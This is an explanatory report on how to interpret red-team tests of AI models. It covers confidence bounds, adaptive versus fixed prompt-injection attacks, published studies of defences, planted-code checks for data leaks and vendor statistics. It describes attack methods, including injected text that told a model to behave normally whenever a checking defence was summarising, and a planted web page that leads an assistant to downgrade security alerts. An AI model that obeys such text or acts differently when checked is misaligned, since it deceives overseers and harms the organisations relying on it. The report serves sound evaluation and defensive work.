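Suppose assessors make 100 attempts and none succeeds. To find the highest success rate p that reasonably fits this result, they solve (1 − p)^100 = 0.05, which gives about 3%. At any higher rate, 100 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, which is what "95% confidence" means here. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

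| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest rate that still fits, at 95% confidence | Chance that a 1% attack would have succeeded at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 18% |
| 100 | 3% | 63% |
| 299 | 1% | 95% |
| 520 | 0.6% | 99.5% |

If the insurer repeats its 20 attempts after the repair and none succeeds, the repair has almost certainly helped, because 20 failures in a row would be very unlikely at the old success rate of about 30%. But the same result could easily occur if 5% of attempts still succeeded. At that rate, a customer who tried 50 times would have a 92% chance of getting a ticket opened.

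Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a clean result can be strong evidence when the failure being tested for is fairly common. Kaur uses the example of AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. A clean result on AdvBench is about 14 times as likely if the true failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it barely helps to distinguish those two rates. Kaur concludes that no fixed set of prompts of practical size is enough for very rare failures.

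### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that one result does not affect the next. Both assumptions are often false.

The attempts in a test may be near copies of each other. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test in which the attack text never changed and the model ran at temperature 0, a setting that makes it pick the most likely next word, with a fixed seed for any random choices. The hundred attempts differed only because of small irregularities in how the server grouped requests. An assessor may learn little more from such a run than from a single attempt. The paper recommends reporting how many distinct responses the attempts produced.

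The chance of success can also differ from one attack text to another. Suppose an assessor has ten texts, one of which always works while the other nine never do. The average success rate is 10%, and the formula predicts that nearly all ten would succeed at least once if each were tried 100 times, but nine would still fail every time.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) replace the single average with a spread of probabilities. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate of jailbreaks after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that an attack that is more dangerous on a single try may be less dangerous over many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack started with a lower success rate than another but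 had overtaken it by 15 attempts.

A success rate also depends on how the tester recognises success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an experiment that sent harmful requests several times without changing them. The success rate was 100% when the check only looked for refusal phrases, 50% when another model judged the answers, and an estimated 42% when people informally reviewed them. Assessors of connected systems can often avoid this problem by checking whether an action took place, for example by looking for the ticket in the ticketing system.

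### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attack texts measures resistance to those texts. A real attacker can see that one has failed and write another.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Their automated attackers proposed a text, observed the result and revised the text. Attack success rose from as low as 1% to over 95% against two defences that rely on marking or repeating parts of the prompt, and from 2% to 96% against a model trained to resist injection.

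One of the defences, MELON, runs the assistant a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the assistant makes the same tool call both times, outside text probably caused it. An attacker who knew this design wrote text instructing the model to behave normally whenever it was summarising, and 95% of attacks succeeded.

The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants, who beat all 40 challenges. Most submissions failed. In the MELON challenge, no more than 2.4% succeeded against any of the six models listed. A defense can stop nearly every attempt and still be beaten when many people keep trying.

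The researchers deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power. Some attackers also saw a detector's confidence score, which an outsider would not normally see. The results therefore show that these defences could be broken, but not how easily a criminal could do it.

Newer models resist familiar attacks much better, but the gap between fixed and adaptive tests remains. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models acting as web-browsing assistants against injections collected mostly from live websites. If an injection failed, other models used the response to rewrite the injection, with up to 64 tries for each of 1,024 tasks. The middle column of the table applies the formula to the first-try success rate, to show what repetition alone would achieve if every try had the same chance of success.

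| Model | Original text, one try | 64 tries at the same chance | Rewritten text, up to 64 tries | Rewritten text, attacks that change data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 79% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 93% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 94% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 95% | 90% |
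| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95% | 91% |

The fixed test would have given a misleading ranking of these models. Kimi K2 looked about three times as safe as Claude Sonnet 5 on the original texts, but was the weakest of the seven after rewriting. For GPT-5.5, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, rewriting succeeded far more often than the formula predicts from repetition. Sonnet 5 resisted much better than the formula predicts, probably because the original texts worked on a few susceptible tasks and had almost no chance on the rest.

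The last column matters most for connected systems because it covers attacks that had to change something rather than just distort an answer. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 resisted these attacks much better, while the other five models still failed on most tasks.

Gray Swan's public contest shows a similar gap. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least some of the time. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks replayed from the contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models.

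Kurakin's team at Google DeepMind then built a stronger attacker from 16 AI agents, which shared notes and could make a total of 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. When the attacker used weaker Gemini models, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all or nearly all scenarios for the first 150 tries. When the attacker used Argon itself, Argon resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 tries and 66% after 320. A test result can therefore become outdated as attackers get better models, even if the assistant never changes.

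These figures do not measure how often attackers would break into Google's products. The team switched off the defences outside the model and asked only for harmless but irrelevant tool calls, such as logging a blood pressure reading while booking a tutor. A model might refuse a plainly harmful call more often. The attacking agents also received a score after every try, whereas someone who emails a company may never learn what its assistant did. But some attackers can get such feedback, as anyone could from the bug-fixing assistant that Eykholt and colleagues tested.

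Defences outside the model have held up better. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences with adaptive attacks. The PIGuard filter blocked every fixed attack but let through 28% of the adaptive ones. Progent, which restricts tool calls by rules outside the model, still gave protection. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), an adaptive attack on Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a standard attack. This second result is weak evidence because the researchers tried only one kind of adaptive attack, which was written by hand.

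An attack may also fail because it was poorly designed, even if the defence is weak. *RAISED* (2026) reports that an automated attacker made no progress against its proposed defence, but does not count this as evidence of safety because the attacker received no signal it could learn from. Assessors can apply the same caution by first checking that their attack works on an unprotected copy of the assistant.

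### A real leak or an invention

An assessor who sees a stranger's medical record in a chat with a language model has to find out whether it is real, because the model can write a convincing record about a patient who does not exist. This doubt does not arise when a database returns a record, since the record must be in the database.

In *URGENT*, a disclosure on Bugcrowd, Uzonyi (2026) describes receiving what looked like another user's health information while using ChatGPT for ordinary purposes. Bugcrowd is a platform where companies reward outsiders for reporting flaws. A reviewer first closed the report as "Not reproducible", but the programme later reopened it, saying that an internal review had validated an underlying technical issue that "occurred only in narrow conditions". OpenAI fixed the issue and paid $2,000, and the report received the highest priority rating.

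The disclosure contradicts itself on its main point, whether OpenAI confirmed that the data came from another user. The abstract says it did, but a later line says OpenAI confirmed neither this nor that the output contained personal information. Uzonyi also writes that the validation depended on a check of internal logs, but elsewhere calls that check an unconfirmed inference. The title mentions prompt injection, although Uzonyi says there was none. Nobody outside OpenAI can test the two suggested causes, a mix-up in temporarily stored data and a missing filter in document search.

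The repair and the payment show that OpenAI found a flaw it took seriously, but not that a real patient's record leaked. Uzonyi argues that detailed, consistent personal data should prompt a check against real records. Such a check is justified, but the detail proves little because models are good at inventing it.

The reviewer also had weak grounds for the first decision. If a fault appears on average once in 1,000 attempts, there is about a 90% chance that 100 attempts will all fail to reproduce it. First assessments can be wrong for other reasons too. The bank, for example, wrongly decided that its assistant's flaw could not affect other customers.

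In a planned test, assessors can settle the question with a planted record:

1. They put a long random code in a record that belongs to Ben's test account. The code must not appear anywhere else.
2. They log in as Ana in a separate browser and ask questions without ever typing the code.
3. They search the assistant's answers for the code and note the time and conversation of any match.

A code of 12 random letters and digits has more than four quintillion possible values, so a model has practically no chance of inventing the right one. The phrases "copper kettle" and "blue heron" are easier for a person to spot, but a random code is better evidence if someone later claims the model made the text up. Putting different codes in Ben's policy, uploaded files and chat history would also show which leaked.

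If the code never appears, the assistant may still have leaked the record without it, or the fault may be too rare to show up in the number of attempts made. Chen and colleagues used a broader check. They filled their test environment with invented private data and defined success before each attack, then used software to examine both the assistant's answer and any changes to the data.

A planted record can't help with an unexpected leak of someone else's data, such as the one Uzonyi reported. Only the operator can compare the leaked text with its records and logs. Similarly, outsiders cannot check CodeWall's counts for Lilli against McKinsey's database.

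### Judging a test by the assistant's behaviour

Penetration testers have traditionally looked for a compromised resource, such as a stolen password or a database opened without permission. Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose also counting a system as penetrated when an attacker makes its AI behave in a way that defeats one of the organisation's objectives, even if every server and account remains secure.

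In one invented example, an assistant sorts security alerts. The attacker has no login but controls a web page that the assistant will read while investigating an alert. The attacker adds text to the page saying that such alerts are false alarms. The assistant lowers the alert's priority, and no analyst looks at it in time. The tester first runs the same alert without the planted text, to confirm that the assistant normally passes it to an analyst, and then repeats the test with the text. This comparison separates the effect of the attack from the assistant's ordinary mistakes.

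The insurer could have a similar problem if a garage's damage report makes the assistant tell Eva that a repair needs no inspection. The assistant would not have opened or changed any record in violation of the insurer's table of permissions, but the insurer might pay a false claim. Under the proposal, this counts as a finding if the insurer has already set the objective that a garage's text must not decide whether an inspection takes place.

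The idea extends conventional testing, as Allahbakhsh and colleagues say themselves. Testers already report faults in business rules, and they would have reported Meta's misdirected reset links without breaking into a server. The paper's most useful addition is to require testers to write down objectives before the test and show each step from the attacker's action to the broken objective.

They acknowledge that several parts remain unsettled, including how to specify objectives, how much evidence an unreliable attack requires and how to score severity. An objective also counts as violated if the AI "materially contributes" to a failure. If Eva skips an inspection partly because of the assistant and partly because she is busy, the definition sets no minimum for the assistant's share. The definition also would not have settled the dispute over Eurostar's chatbot, because people would still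 have had to agree on which objective the altered answers violated.

An organisation can fill part of this gap by setting a limit before testing. The insurer might require 95% confidence that planted text changes fewer than 1% of inspection decisions. Meeting that requirement would take 299 independent attempts without a success. The insurer would also have to specify whether the attacker may adapt and how many tries each attacker gets, since testing 299 old texts would provide little evidence about a new one.

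### What testing firms' totals show

Companies that sell penetration tests also publish totals from their customers' results. Cobalt found that 32% of flaws in AI applications are high risk, compared with 12% overall. These figures describe the mix of flaws, not how secure the applications are. The repair rates also need careful interpretation.

Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, which announced its April 2026 report, says that customers had fixed 38% of the high-risk flaws in AI applications. It also says that the typical organisation fixes 86% of its high-risk flaws, but that only 52% of all high-risk flaws are fixed within five years. The 86% and 52% can both be true if a few organisations leave very large numbers of flaws unfixed. If the 38% is a share of all high-risk flaws in AI applications, as it seems to be, it is fairer to compare it with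 the 52%.

AI applications are also newer than most other software, so their owners may have had less time to fix flaws. Cobalt's chief technology officer blames the low repair rate mainly on flaws in the models, which customers often cannot fix. If that is right, some flaws may still be listed as unfixed after a company has made them harmless by removing the assistant's access to data.

The figures do not establish a trend either. Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, from 2025, gave a repair rate of 21% for generative AI applications. The later rate of 38% may not reflect an improvement, because the earlier figure seems to cover flaws of every severity and the later one only high-risk flaws.

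The meaning of the 32% has also changed. BetaNews' *Organizations fix under half of exploitable vulnerabilities* (2025) reported it as the share of tests that found a serious flaw, whereas Cobalt's 2026 figure is the share of flaws that are serious. If ten tests each find ten flaws, three of them serious, then 30% of the flaws are serious but 100% of the tests found a serious flaw.

Even the reported sample size varies. The April announcement mentions more than 2,700 organisations, while Cobalt's *5 Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) mentions over 1,500 customers. An outside research group, the Cyentia Institute, analysed the test data, which makes errors in the calculations less likely, but Cobalt's customers may still differ from other organisations. Cobalt also has a commercial interest, since it sells the continuous penetration testing that its announcement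 recommends.

The "one in five" in the announcement's title comes from a separate survey of 450 security professionals. It is the share who said their organisation had had a security incident involving a language model in the past year. Another 18% were unsure and 19% preferred not to say, so the true share among those surveyed could be anywhere from about 20% to 57%.
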